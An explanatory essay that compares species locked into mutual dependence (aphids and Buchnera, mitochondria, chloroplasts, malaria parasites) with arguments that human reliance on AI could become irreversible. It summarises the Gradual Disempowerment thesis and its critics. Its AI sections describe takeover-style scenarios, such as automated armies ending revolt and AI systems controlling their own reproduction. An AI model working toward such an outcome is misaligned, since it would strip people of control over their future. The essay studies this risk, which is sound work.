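# Can human dependence on AI become irreversible? Evidence from species that cannot live without each other

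## The question, and the argument about AI that it tests

Some organisms have relied on a partner of another species for so long that they can no longer survive without it. Aphids, for example, are small insects that feed on plant sap, which lacks some of the amino acids that animals need to build proteins. A bacterium called *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives in special cells inside the aphid's body, makes the missing ones. People are handing a growing share of their work and decisions to artificial intelligence. Some researchers argue that this too could become a dependence that nobody can undo, and that humanity could lose its influence over its own future in the process. Partnerships between species offer a way to examine this claim, because some ended, others apparently could not, and biologists often know why.

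### Helpful partners and indispensable ones

Many partners help without becoming indispensable. Some insects carry bacteria that protect them from infectious disease. Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, a review of partnerships between microbes and larger organisms, point out that the value of this protection depends on the surroundings. Where the disease is common, the bacteria help the insect a great deal. Where it is absent, they still use up the insect's resources and may become rarer in the population as a result. An insect can live without these bacteria, but an aphid that loses the bacterium *Buchnera* has no other source for what it makes.

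Biologists call the larger organism in such a pair the host, and the smaller one that lives in or on it the symbiont. A mutualism is a relationship in which two species both do better than they would without each other. A partner is facultative if the organism benefits from it but can survive and reproduce without it, and obligate if the organism cannot. Sometimes only one partner needs the other. For example, a symbiont may be unable to live outside its host, even though the host would do well alone.

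Benefit and need are easy to confuse, partly because biologists usually test for both by removing a microbe and seeing how its host fares. Gerardo and Hurst warn that removal may harm a host that has adapted to the microbe's presence, even if the microbe never did anything useful for the host's ancestors. Similarly, a company that would collapse without a particular software system needs that system, but may be no better off than it was before installing it.

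Dependence often deepens as genes decay. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as an instruction, usually for building a protein. Copying DNA occasionally introduces errors, called mutations, and some of these break the gene. As long as the organism needs the protein, individuals that inherit a broken copy leave fewer offspring, so the broken copy tends to disappear from the population. Once a partner supplies the same product, individuals with a broken copy do as well as their neighbours. The damage then persists and accumulates, even if losing the gene brings no benefit. This weakening of natural selection on a trait that is no longer needed is called relaxed selection.

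Gerardo and Hurst describe two further causes of gene loss in symbionts. Selection can favour losing a chemical pathway that the partner already performs, and harmful mutations accumulate in small populations whose members do not exchange genes. Bacteria that move into a host's cells lose genes faster than their free-living ancestors did, and losing a pathway can leave them unable to live outside the host again.

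The details differ for human skills. A person who delegates a task to an AI system may lose the ability to do it unaided within months or years (deskilling), but may regain it by practising. A society loses a technique when the people who know it stop teaching it. In all these cases, little maintains the ability while a partner or tool supplies the result, because lacking it does little harm. "Capacity loss" means any such loss, whether of a gene, a skill or a technique.

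### Four meanings of "irreversible"

People who call a dependence irreversible may be describing any of four situations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

1. Removal is fatal. The organism dies or cannot reproduce if the partner disappears. Early botanists found that *Psychotria* plants failed to develop when they washed the bacteria off the seeds.
2. The ability is gone. The gene has vanished from the species, or the last person who knew the technique has died. This may do no harm at all while the supplier remains.
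3. The ability cannot return in the time that matters. A hospital whose software fails on Monday needs staff who can work without it on Monday, and a year-long training course does not help.
4. The ability could return in time, but nobody will bear the cost. A firm may know exactly how to do a job by hand and still refuse, because its competitors would undercut it.

The third and fourth situations are forms of lock-in, one by time and one by cost. Lock-in by cost can happen without any loss of capacity, since everybody may still remember the old method. An organism that would die without a partner is not always tied to a particular one. It may switch to another that does the same job, which biologists would count as partner replacement, but it still depends on that function. Reversion is more demanding because the organism must return to living without any such partner.

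Writers on AI tend to run these meanings together. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an "irreversible entanglement" in which people have lost the skills they would need to take back control. In the same paragraph they compare AI to the power grid, which a society could switch off only with immense harm to itself. They add that separating essential infrastructure from AI might risk collapse, which comes close to saying that removal would be fatal. Retraining people might restore the lost skills, but it would not reduce the harm from switching AI off.

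Dependence is also distinct from loss of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how AI could end or permanently subordinate human civilisation, sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. On this account, dependence on automated systems does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment.

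### The gradual disempowerment argument

The best-known argument that dependence on AI could become irreversible is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025). They also produced a version that year for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve either deliberate misuse or an AI system that suddenly seizes control. Kulveit and colleagues asked whether humanity could instead lose its influence through many small steps, each sensible to whoever takes it, with no AI plotting anything. They use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. Their argument is roughly as follows.

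1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice are the visible controls. Behind them lies a less visible one: states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers, whose wages in turn make them customers. "Rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income more than on taxes, show how a government can grow more independent of its citizens when it needs them less.
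2. AI removes the need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. AI could do both.
3. Competition punishes those who hold back. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses ground to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
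4. People stop investing in skills before automation arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". When a task looks likely to be automated, employers have less reason to train anyone for it and individuals have less reason to learn it. Money and effort go into AI instead, which brings the automation closer and makes it more necessary when it comes.
5. Economy, culture and state weaken each other's safeguards. Suppose that a government taxes AI profits and shares them out among citizens who can no longer earn wages. The citizens now depend on the government for their income, while the government has stopped depending on them for its revenue. Companies, for their part, can spend their growing profits on shaping both policy and public opinion.
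6. The loss becomes "effectively irreversible". Automated police and armies would have no officers who might refuse an order, and surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. Revolt, the last resort of populations throughout history, would weaken along with everything else.

The end state has a milder and a harsher form. In the milder form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have very little say. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain land, energy or food in an economy where those resources go to other uses.

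Most of this chain is about bargaining power, meaning what people can obtain because others need something from them. A hand weaver undercut by a power loom loses customers but no skill. Similarly, people could keep all their abilities while AI ends the dependence of states and firms on them, competition exerts pressure, and safeguards fail. The disinvestment step is different because people lose the abilities themselves.

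The final step draws on both kinds of loss and on a third problem, in which people keep their abilities but the task becomes too hard for them. Kulveit and colleagues describe, for example, financial markets that move too quickly for people to take part in and laws too complex for people to follow unaided.

Research on hosts and symbionts largely documents lost abilities, so it is most relevant to the parts of the argument about disinvestment and whether a lost ability can return. It offers some evidence, though less, about bargaining power. Gerardo and Hurst explain that when a symbiont passes from parent to offspring (vertical transmission), its reproduction depends on its host's, so selection favours symbionts that help. The interests of host and symbiont still need not match completely, and each may exploit the other a little.

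Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas and practices have always needed people to carry them, and those that badly damaged their communities tended to disappear when the communities failed. A culture that AI systems produced and passed on among themselves would not have that limit. People would then need the systems without the systems needing them, whereas an aphid and its bacteria cannot live without each other. Whether this happens depends on how long AI continues to need humans, which other researchers have modelled as a bargain between two partners, and on whether humans and AI might instead merge into one evolving unit, as some have proposed.

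Several papers from 2026 link the loss of human ability more closely to the loss of human power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset its own goals, and describes how many local, often rational delegations could erode that capacity. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets out an explicit causal chain. Institutions come to regard human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. Delegation erodes human capacity, and people without that capacity cannot contest decisions, so the arrangement becomes permanent. If lost ability does cause lost power in this way, biological evidence about capacity loss matters much more than it does for the original argument, in which people could lose power while keeping their skills.

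*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, describes another possible route, which involves values. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working without AI, while producing work that reflects values those people would not have expressed. Important work would then drift away from human values even though humans still took part in it.

### Objections and replies

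The argument has spread beyond the research literature. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) reported that one researcher described the problem as "a civilization-scale problem". 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, calls the problem potentially very important in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, but notes disagreement over how serious it is.

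The most detailed criticism of its social assumptions is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), which examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues together with a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up to a collapse. Jedlička argues that both are technologically deterministic because they assume that technical progress drives history and that society only responds to it. Both accounts include feedback loops, but according to Jedlička these loops only make matters worse, and neither account includes negative feedback, which slows or reverses a trend.

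Jedlička then sets out social mechanisms that could supply it. People respond to what they believe is happening. Depositors, for example, can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Beliefs can also lead to organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. People who feel that a freedom is threatened often act to restore it, a tendency psychologists call reactance. The European Union, China and the United States also have different institutions and are regulating AI differently, so diverging paths are more likely than the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

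This critique centers on anticipation. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a supposed threshold beyond which machine intelligence transforms everything. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation that this threshold is approaching. The break occurs when people's reaction becomes powerful enough to redirect how societies develop, deploy or govern AI. This reaction could come before the technology does, and could even prevent it.

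Jedlička concludes only that AI futures will probably branch, and that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. But Jedlička also grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacked. The gradual scenario might hold for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and some paths could still end in disempowerment. One of the mechanisms even works against reversal. People whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, or who have grown attached to AI companions, may form a voting bloc that defends the new arrangement, which would be a form of lock-in by cost.

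Defenders can answer the point about negative feedback largely from the original argument. Strikes, boycotts, tax resistance and revolts are all negative feedback. Kulveit and colleagues discuss most of them, and claim that these checks work because somebody needs the people who withdraw their cooperation. A writers' strike hurts a studio that cannot make films without writers. On this view, past resistance happened while human labour still mattered, so it cannot show what resistance would achieve once that had changed. Jedlička's emphasis on anticipation suggests a reply, which is that people may organise while their labour still counts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would organise before their labour stopped mattering.

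Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about differences between countries. If some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI to keep their people in charge, the most powerful economies might be the ones whose populations have the least influence. Diversity would protect people only if the cautious countries could withstand competition from the others or reach an agreement with them.

Jan Kulveit's later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, describes a pattern in conversations about the paper. When listeners hear that people may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth, and if the concern is that the state may stop responding to people, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but Kulveit objects that the falling need for humans weakens all these systems at the same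 time, so people cannot rely on any of them to correct the others.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that people could coordinate even if they saw the danger. Mowshowitz thinks stopping the use of existing AI systems would be much harder than stopping their development, because it would mean restraining every firm, government and individual who gains from them. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that humans were never in control, and that competing AIs would check one another. Mowshowitz replies that power has always required human cooperation, and that checks among AIs would protect people no better than rivalry among humans protects monkeys.

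Tom Davidson makes a different criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which is presented as rough notes. Davidson accepts most of the argument's account of how society would change but disputes who would lose power. Davidson argues that the convincing versions either rely on AI that doesn't pursue what people want or end with a small group of people holding power. Wages may vanish, but humans would still own capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers. Davidson estimates that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. However, Davidson found the argument more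 convincing than expected when trying to build its strongest version.

Defenders can reply that ownership on paper may stop conferring control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for this outcome, in which formal authority remains after effective influence has gone. British monarchs, for example, still formally hold powers that ministers exercise. The example is awkward for both sides, though, because English kings lost much of that power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like the open conflict Jedlička expects than a gradual, peaceful shift.

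Davidson's remaining objection is that people will understand a gradual problem better as it unfolds, and can respond then with the help of powerful AI. Mowshowitz partly agrees, and would welcome help from AI that people had already aligned, but warns that some steps may be irreversible by then. He distinguishes human extinction from an earlier "point of no return", after which people have no plausible way to recover control. Life could seem normal for years between the two.

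## Mitochondria and chloroplasts: genes that moved to the host

Biologists can say fairly exactly which step in one very old partnership cannot be undone. The cells of animals, plants and fungi contain mitochondria, small compartments that use oxygen to release energy from food. Plant and algal cells also contain chloroplasts, which capture energy from sunlight. Both descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and both still carry a little DNA. Over time, most of the genes they need ended up in the nucleus, a separate compartment that holds the rest of the cell's DNA.

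### From bacterium to organelle

Mitochondria and chloroplasts are organelles, which are specialised compartments of a cell. Mitochondria have been evolving inside host cells for roughly 2 billion years and chloroplasts for about 1.5 billion, according to *A Census of Nuclear Cyanobacterial Recruits in the Plant Kingdom*. Chloroplasts descend from a cyanobacterium, a type of bacterium that lives by photosynthesis. Some of its descendants no longer photosynthesise, and the term "plastid" includes both these and chloroplasts.

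Nobody knows how the first of these partnerships began. Many theories start with two microbes that together broke down food that neither could use alone. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, warn against inferring how the partnership began from how it works now, because millions of years of joint evolution have changed what each side gains and loses. They lean towards an exploitative start, in which either a parasite invaded a larger cell or a larger cell swallowed prey that survived inside it. They add that one could describe modern cells as exploiting their mitochondria for energy, so the relationship may not be a mutualism even now.

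The loss of genes is much better documented. *Understanding protein import in diverse non-green plastids* reports that free-living cyanobacteria have roughly 3,000 to 7,500 genes, while the chloroplast of a land plant keeps about 90 that code for proteins. Mitochondria usually keep fewer. *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* (Maier, Zauner and colleagues, 2013) gives a range from 3 protein-coding genes in the malaria parasite to 63 in the single-celled organism *Reclinomonas*. Human mitochondrial DNA codes for 13 proteins. Yet mitochondria and plastids each contain more than 1,000 different proteins. The cell makes nearly all of them outside the organelle, from genes in the nucleus, and then imports them.

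These figures combine two kinds of change. Some of the bacterium's genes disappeared because the host already had genes that did the same job, which is plain capacity loss. Others moved to the nucleus and still work there. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) estimates that early mitochondria lost 1,000 to 3,000 genes or passed them to the nucleus. In thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, about 18 per cent of the genes in the nucleus came from the cyanobacterium, according to *Plastid genes in motion* (Zhong, Kuijl-van den Berg and Chung, 2026). The cell as a whole can still use a gene that moved, but the organelle can no longer make the protein for itself, so it is as dependent as if the gene had vanished.

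### How a gene moves

The process, which biologists call endosymbiotic gene transfer, takes several steps.

1. DNA escapes. An organelle bursts, for example under heat stress, and its DNA spills into the surrounding cell.
2. The DNA enters the nucleus and inserts itself into a chromosome. It does so where both strands of the chromosome have broken and the cell's repair enzymes are rejoining the ends.
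3. The gene gains a switch. Genes in the nucleus need different start signals (promoters) from genes in organelles, so a newly arrived gene usually does nothing. A chance rearrangement may later place it next to a suitable promoter.
4. The gene gains an address label. The cell now makes the protein outside the organelle, and the protein needs a short extra stretch at one end, called a transit peptide, to get back in.
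5. Both copies work side by side, and the cell could lose either one without harm.
6. The old copy decays. Under relaxed selection it collects damaging mutations until it stops working or disappears.

Most pieces of DNA never get beyond the second step, and many that reach it are later lost. Sheppard and Timmis (2009), in *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*, examined nine lines of tobacco plants that had recently acquired a chloroplast gene in the nucleus but passed it on unreliably. In all nine, this happened because cells had deleted the nuclear copy. While the original gene in the chloroplast still works, losing the copy does the plant no harm and returns it to its earlier state.

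This changes at the last step, when the organelle's copy of the gene fails. Zhong and colleagues explain that the nuclear copy is then essential, and they describe the replacement as irreversible from that point. Two of the four meanings of "irreversible" now apply, though neither did after the copying alone. The organelle can no longer make the gene's product itself, and removing the nuclear copy would harm or kill the cell.

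Living plants show different stages of the process. In thale cress, a nuclear gene has taken over the work of the chloroplast gene *rps16*. Zhong and colleagues report that the chloroplast still reads its old copy, which no longer has a function. Tomato and rice also have a working version in the nucleus, but it is unclear whether their chloroplast copies have decayed. Another chloroplast gene, *accD*, helps make fatty acids and is essential in tobacco. *Complete plastid genome sequence of Primula sinensis (Primulaceae)* lists several distantly related plant families in which the chloroplast copy is broken or missing. In a few species, including white clover, researchers have found a nuclear version whose front end differs completely from the original and looks like a transit peptide.

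### Measuring the rate in tobacco

For a long time biologists could only infer these transfers from their results. In 2003 two groups measured them as they happened.

In *Direct measurement of the transfer rate of chloroplast DNA into the nucleus*, Huang, Ayliffe and Timmis (2003) inserted a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin into the chloroplast DNA of tobacco. They designed the gene to work only in the nucleus, and used pollen from these plants to fertilise ordinary ones. Tobacco seedlings normally inherit their chloroplasts from the mother, so a seedling could resist kanamycin only if the gene had moved into the nucleus on the father's side. Of about 250,000 seedlings, 16 were resistant, or roughly one for every 16,000 pollen grains. These plants passed the resistance to their offspring the way plants pass on nuclear genes.

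Stegemann and colleagues ran a similar test on leaves in *High-frequency gene transfer from the chloroplast genome to the nucleus* (2003). They placed pieces of leaf on a medium containing kanamycin, where new shoots could grow only from cells in which the gene had reached the nucleus. About one transfer occurred per hundred leaf pieces of some 50,000 cells each, or one in five million cells. The rate in pollen was about 300 times higher. One likely reason is that chloroplasts and their DNA break down as pollen matures, which releases a lot of DNA.

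To find out what limits the rate of transfer, Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues (2025), in *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair*, disabled one or the other of the two main pathways that tobacco uses to mend broken chromosomes. Transfers in pollen rose 5- to 20-fold, even though repair enzymes are what join stray DNA to the chromosome. This was apparently because breaks stayed open longer, which gave stray DNA more time to get in before the remaining pathway closed them. In leaves, the gene reached the nucleus about as often as before, but it became a permanent part of a chromosome more often. Insertion into the chromosome, rather than leakage of DNA from the organelles, therefore seems to limit the rate.

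In the same experiments, Gonzalez-Duran and colleagues found that transfers kept accumulating at a steady pace for as long as the leaf pieces stayed on the kanamycin. The 2003 figure of one in five million leaf cells therefore depends on how long the earlier group left its leaf pieces there, which was 60 days.

These are all counts of DNA that reached the nucleus, and few of the arrivals would have replaced an original gene. The experimenters had already supplied the nuclear switch, and the resistance protein did not need an address label because it works outside the chloroplast. Huang and colleagues note that a gene rarely becomes a working part of the nucleus. But the experiments could not detect transfers of other pieces of chloroplast DNA, so the total number of arrivals must be considerably higher. The first two steps are common enough to happen in any field of tobacco, while the later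 steps have happened a few thousand times over more than a billion years.

### Why the traffic runs mostly one way

*Patterns of Genomic Integration of Nuclear Chloroplast DNA Fragments in Plant Species* notes that DNA moves from organelles to the nucleus far more often than in the other direction. Part of the reason is that a plant cell may contain dozens of chloroplasts and can survive if one bursts, but it has only one nucleus and would die if that burst.

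If this is right, transfers should be rarer in cells with only one chloroplast. The available evidence supports this, since transfers are less frequent in *Chlamydomonas*, a green alga with one chloroplast, than in land plants with many. Barbrook and colleagues called the idea the "limited transfer window hypothesis", and *Parallel evolution of highly conserved plastid genome architecture* uses it to interpret the history of red algae. Under this hypothesis, early hosts contained several of the new symbionts and could not control how they divided. Genes for cell division then reached the nucleus from symbionts that had burst, which allowed the host to limit the number of symbionts. Once a cell had only one symbiont left, it would die if that symbiont burst, so gene transfer largely stopped.

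*Cellular and environmental dynamics influence species-specific extents of organelle gene retention* also explains why genes tend to fare better in the nucleus. Organelle DNA suffers more chemical damage and copying errors. Sexual reproduction reshuffles nuclear genes, which helps selection remove harmful mutations. Organelle genes mostly aren't reshuffled this way, so harmful mutations steadily build up in them, a process called Muller's ratchet. When a gene has one copy in the nucleus and another in the organelle, the organelle copy is therefore more likely to fail first.

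### Why some genes stayed

Given the pressures that move genes to the nucleus, it is odd that any remain in the organelles. One explanation is that many of the proteins organelles still make are hydrophobic (they repel water and sit inside membranes), and such proteins may be hard to import. Consistent with this, across species, genes for hydrophobic proteins are more likely to have stayed in the organelles.

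Allen (2026), in *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane*, argues instead that the genes stayed because each organelle needs local control. Photosynthesis passes electrons along a chain of proteins. If one part of the chain runs faster than the next, electrons leak out and form chemicals that can kill the cell. Allen imagines a cell with 100 chloroplasts whose genes have all moved to the nucleus. When one chloroplast runs short of a protein, the nucleus makes more. But the cell cannot direct the extra protein to the chloroplast that lacks it, so the other 99 receive too much and fall out of balance. A chloroplast with its own copy of the gene can correct the shortage without disturbing the others.

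Experiments support part of this. Chloroplasts extracted from pea plants change which proteins they make according to the state of their electron chain, even without a nucleus. Allen also points out that the proteins chloroplasts still encode have no single physical property in common. Algae with one chloroplast per cell are harder to fit into the thought experiment, because they have kept chloroplast genes even though there is only one chloroplast to send the protein to. The limited transfer window offers a different explanation, that their genes can no longer leave the chloroplast.

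A recent experiment tested whether genes that never moved in nature could do so. *Transfer of chloroplast rbcL and atpB genes to nucleus enables partial rescue* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 species of green algae and plants and found 41 genes that all of them had kept in the chloroplast. The researchers chose two of these genes, took *Chlamydomonas* strains that lacked one or the other, and put a version of the missing gene into the nucleus, with a switch that works there and a label that directs the protein to the chloroplast. Both proteins reached their normal places in the chloroplast, but only at 7 to 10 per cent of the usual level for the first and under 6 per cent for the second. The first strain recovered much of its ability to live on light. The second could do so only in air with 5 per cent carbon dioxide, more than a hundred times the normal concentration. Both genes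 could therefore work from the nucleus, but much less well than from the chloroplast. The experiment does not settle which explanation is right, because poor import and poor regulation could each contribute to such a result.

### Which partner resembles humanity?

Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that once lived independently, but none can now live outside a cell, because the nucleus holds the genes for nearly all of their proteins. The host came to depend on them too, and with very few exceptions a cell that loses its mitochondria dies. This mutual dependence is unequal, because the host largely controls when its mitochondria multiply and they have no similar control over the host.

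Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, disputes the hope that humans and advanced AI will stay on good terms because each will need the other. Mohseni argues that the best-known lasting relationships between very unequal partners are not balanced partnerships, and gives mitochondria as an example, since the movement of their genes put the host in control. Mohseni is concerned with AI that is far more capable than people, so humanity corresponds to the bacterium in this comparison.

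The transfer of skills from people to machines fits that comparison quite well. Suppose a company trains an AI system on the work of its experts. At first both can do the job, like the two working copies of a gene, and the company could drop the system without much trouble. If it then stops hiring and training people because the system is good enough, the human skills decay and only the system can do the job. The biology suggests that the time to act is while both copies still work, and that we should watch whether anyone is maintaining the human skills.

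Humanity can also be compared to the host. People have adopted AI because it is useful and are coming to rely on it, but they still decide how many AI systems to build and run. A host may be unable to survive without its partner and still control it, in which case it is dependent but not disempowered. The present situation looks more like this, although that would change if AI systems came to control their own production. The right comparison therefore depends more on which side controls the other's reproduction than on which side needs the other.

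Mitochondria also complicate the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that states and firms serve people partly because they need them. Cells depend almost entirely on their mitochondria, which has ensured that mitochondria survive but has not given them any independence. This may be because mitochondria cannot withhold their work, as workers can by striking. Mohseni notes that the mechanisms that protect partners in a mutualism all require leverage, meaning the ability to withhold something the other side needs. On this view, AI's continued need for people would protect them only if they could also refuse to provide what it needs.

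Neither comparison should be treated as strong evidence on its own. A mitochondrion cannot recover a lost gene the way people can relearn a skill. People can also foresee the process and decide to keep both copies, which no cell could do.

### A microbe that lost its mitochondria

For about two decades, biologists believed that every cell with a nucleus had mitochondria or some remnant of them. Many microbes that live without oxygen have only reduced mitochondria, some of which produce no energy at all, but the microbes still need them. The usual explanation was that these remnants assemble iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that certain essential proteins need to work. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* describes this as the only kind of synthesis that researchers had found in every reduced mitochondrion they had studied.

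The exception is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals, where there is little oxygen. Karnkowska, Hampl and their colleagues sequenced its genome in 2016 and searched it for genes linked to mitochondria, including those for importing proteins and for assembling iron–sulphur clusters in the usual way, but found none. To check that they hadn't simply missed these genes, they used very similar methods to look for other standard parts of a complex cell, and found those easily. Nobody had seen a mitochondrion in *Monocercomonoides* under the electron microscope either.

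They did find a different set of genes for making iron–sulphur clusters, the SUF system, which is common in bacteria. An ancestor had acquired it by horizontal gene transfer, the passing of genes between organisms that are not parent and offspring. *Monocercomonoides* appears to make its clusters in the main body of the cell, where it also produces all its energy without oxygen. Together, these two changes left the mitochondrion with no essential function.

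The substitute pathway was almost certainly in place before the mitochondrion disappeared. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers this order from *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, the closest known relative of *Monocercomonoides*, which has the SUF genes and still has a reduced mitochondrion. A later comparison, *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (2023), confirmed the loss in all three species it examined from the oxymonads, the group that includes *Monocercomonoides*, and dated it to about 100 million years ago.

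This counts as reversion, because the organism lives without its former partner. However, it obtained another method from elsewhere rather than recovering whatever method its ancestors used before they had mitochondria, and it cannot regain the oxygen-based energy production that mitochondria provide.

When Karnkowska and Hampl wrote, this was the only known loss of mitochondria, and only two losses of plastids were well documented, both in parasites. *Cryptosporidium*, which infects the human gut, came to rely on its host's metabolism for what the plastid had supplied. *Haematodinium*, which infects crabs and other shellfish, had kept its own versions of the necessary pathways outside the plastid. All three organisms had another source of the organelle's essential products, though each acquired it in a different way.

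### Malaria parasites and one missing compound

Malaria parasites also have a plastid, called the apicoplast, which they inherited from an ancestor related to algae. It no longer photosynthesises, but the parasites die if they lose it. Ellen Yeh and Joseph DeRisi investigated why in *Chemical Rescue of Malaria Parasites Lacking an Apicoplast* (2011).

Yeh and DeRisi grew the parasites in human red blood cells and treated them with antibiotics that stop the plastid from maintaining itself. Normally this kills the parasites' descendants. The researchers then added isopentenyl pyrophosphate, a small molecule that the parasite makes in its plastid and that cells use to build many larger ones. The parasites lost the plastid and its DNA entirely, but kept multiplying as long as the compound was in the dish. When the researchers withheld it, the parasites died.

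In the blood stage of infection, then, the parasite needed only one product from its plastid to survive. It may need more in its other stages, in the liver and in mosquitoes. The parasites that lost the plastid were still dependent, because they now got the compound from the laboratory. This is partner replacement, and they would not survive in a patient, whose blood does not provide enough of the compound.

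*Monocercomonoides* went further because it acquired the means to make the substance, not just the substance itself. Both cases still fit Zachar and Boza's point that a partnership between microbes that feed each other can look obligate but turn out to be facultative when another source provides the same substance. An observer who saw only that the cell dies without its organelle could not tell whether the cell needed one thing from it or many.

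That number is easy to get wrong. *Entamoeba histolytica*, a parasite that causes dysentery, has a reduced mitochondrion that produces no energy and very probably no iron–sulphur clusters. It has kept the organelle, although the usual explanation implies that it could have lost it. Karnkowska and Hampl suggest that the organelle supplies certain sulphur compounds which the parasite needs to form cysts, the tough capsules in which it survives between hosts. A laboratory test that never required the parasite to form a cyst might have missed this need. Similarly, an office that switched off its AI system for a quiet week could find the daily work manageable and still not discover what the system contributed to the annual accounts.

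## Aphids and their bacteria: decay inside a closed partnership

Many of the genes that left mitochondria still work in the cell's nucleus, but most of the genes that *Buchnera* has lost while living inside aphids simply disappeared. Its history shows how a dependence can deepen without benefiting either partner.

### What each partner supplies

*Buchnera* makes the amino acids that are scarce in the aphid's sugary diet, including essential ones, which animals cannot make. In return it gets food and shelter inside the aphid's cells. The aphid partly controls the supply, because a transport protein in these cells slows the bacterium's production when there is already enough.

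Aphid mothers pass *Buchnera* bacteria directly to their developing young. *Heritable symbiosis*, Bennett and Moran's 2015 review of inherited partnerships, estimates that an ancestor of the aphids acquired *Buchnera* 150 million years ago. Almost all of the roughly 5,000 aphid species still have it.

*Buchnera* has since lost many genes that most bacteria need, but kept those for making essential amino acids. *Winding paths to simplicity* (Lo, Huang and Kuo, 2016) lists its genome (its complete DNA) in pea aphids as about 641,000 letters long, with 583 genes that code for proteins. A strain of its relative *Escherichia coli*, which does not depend on a single host, is listed with 5.5 million letters and 5,361 such genes.

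The aphid's dependence now goes beyond food. Bennett and Moran report that females without *Buchnera* have few or no offspring even when their diet contains enough nutrients. Over millions of years, aphids accumulated mutations that were harmless only while the bacteria were present. Malaria parasites could survive without their plastid when given one compound, but supplying the amino acids that *Buchnera* provides does not end an aphid's need for the bacteria.

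### How bacteria decay by chance

An adult aphid contains about 12 million *Buchnera*, according to *Direct flow cytometry measurements reveal a fine-tuning of symbiotic cell dynamics*. Very few have descendants in the next generation. Experiments on pea aphids suggest that chance affects the inherited population about as strongly as it would if only 10 to 20 bacteria had founded it.

Suppose ten bacteria start the population in each aphid, and all multiply equally fast. In the first aphid, three of the ten have no harmful mutations. Her descendants might inherit the following bacteria.

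| Founding bacteria in | No harmful mutations | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aphid | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Her daughter | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Her granddaughter | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Undamaged bacteria make up 30 per cent of the first aphid's population. The chance that ten random picks include none of them is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3 per cent. The chance that the picks include exactly one, as in the table, is higher, at about 12 per cent. Undamaged bacteria then make up 10 per cent of the daughter's population, and the chance that the next ten picks include none of them is 35 per cent.

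After that, the best bacteria left in this family have one harmful mutation. Many free-living bacteria can take up DNA from each other, so one with a damaged gene could replace it with a working copy from another whose damage is in a different gene. *Buchnera* does not exchange genes in this way. A second mutation could reverse the first, but this is rare, and it cannot restore a deleted gene. New mutations keep arising, so the bacteria with one mutation may be lost in the same way, then those with two. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after a tool that turns in only one direction.

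Other aphid families may still carry undamaged bacteria. If the damage is serious, those families will have more offspring and the damaged bacteria will become rarer. The ratchet therefore works best on damage that affects an aphid's success too little for selection to remove it reliably, and it works faster when there are fewer aphids. Genes can be lost this way even if losing them saves no energy and doesn't benefit the aphid or the bacteria.

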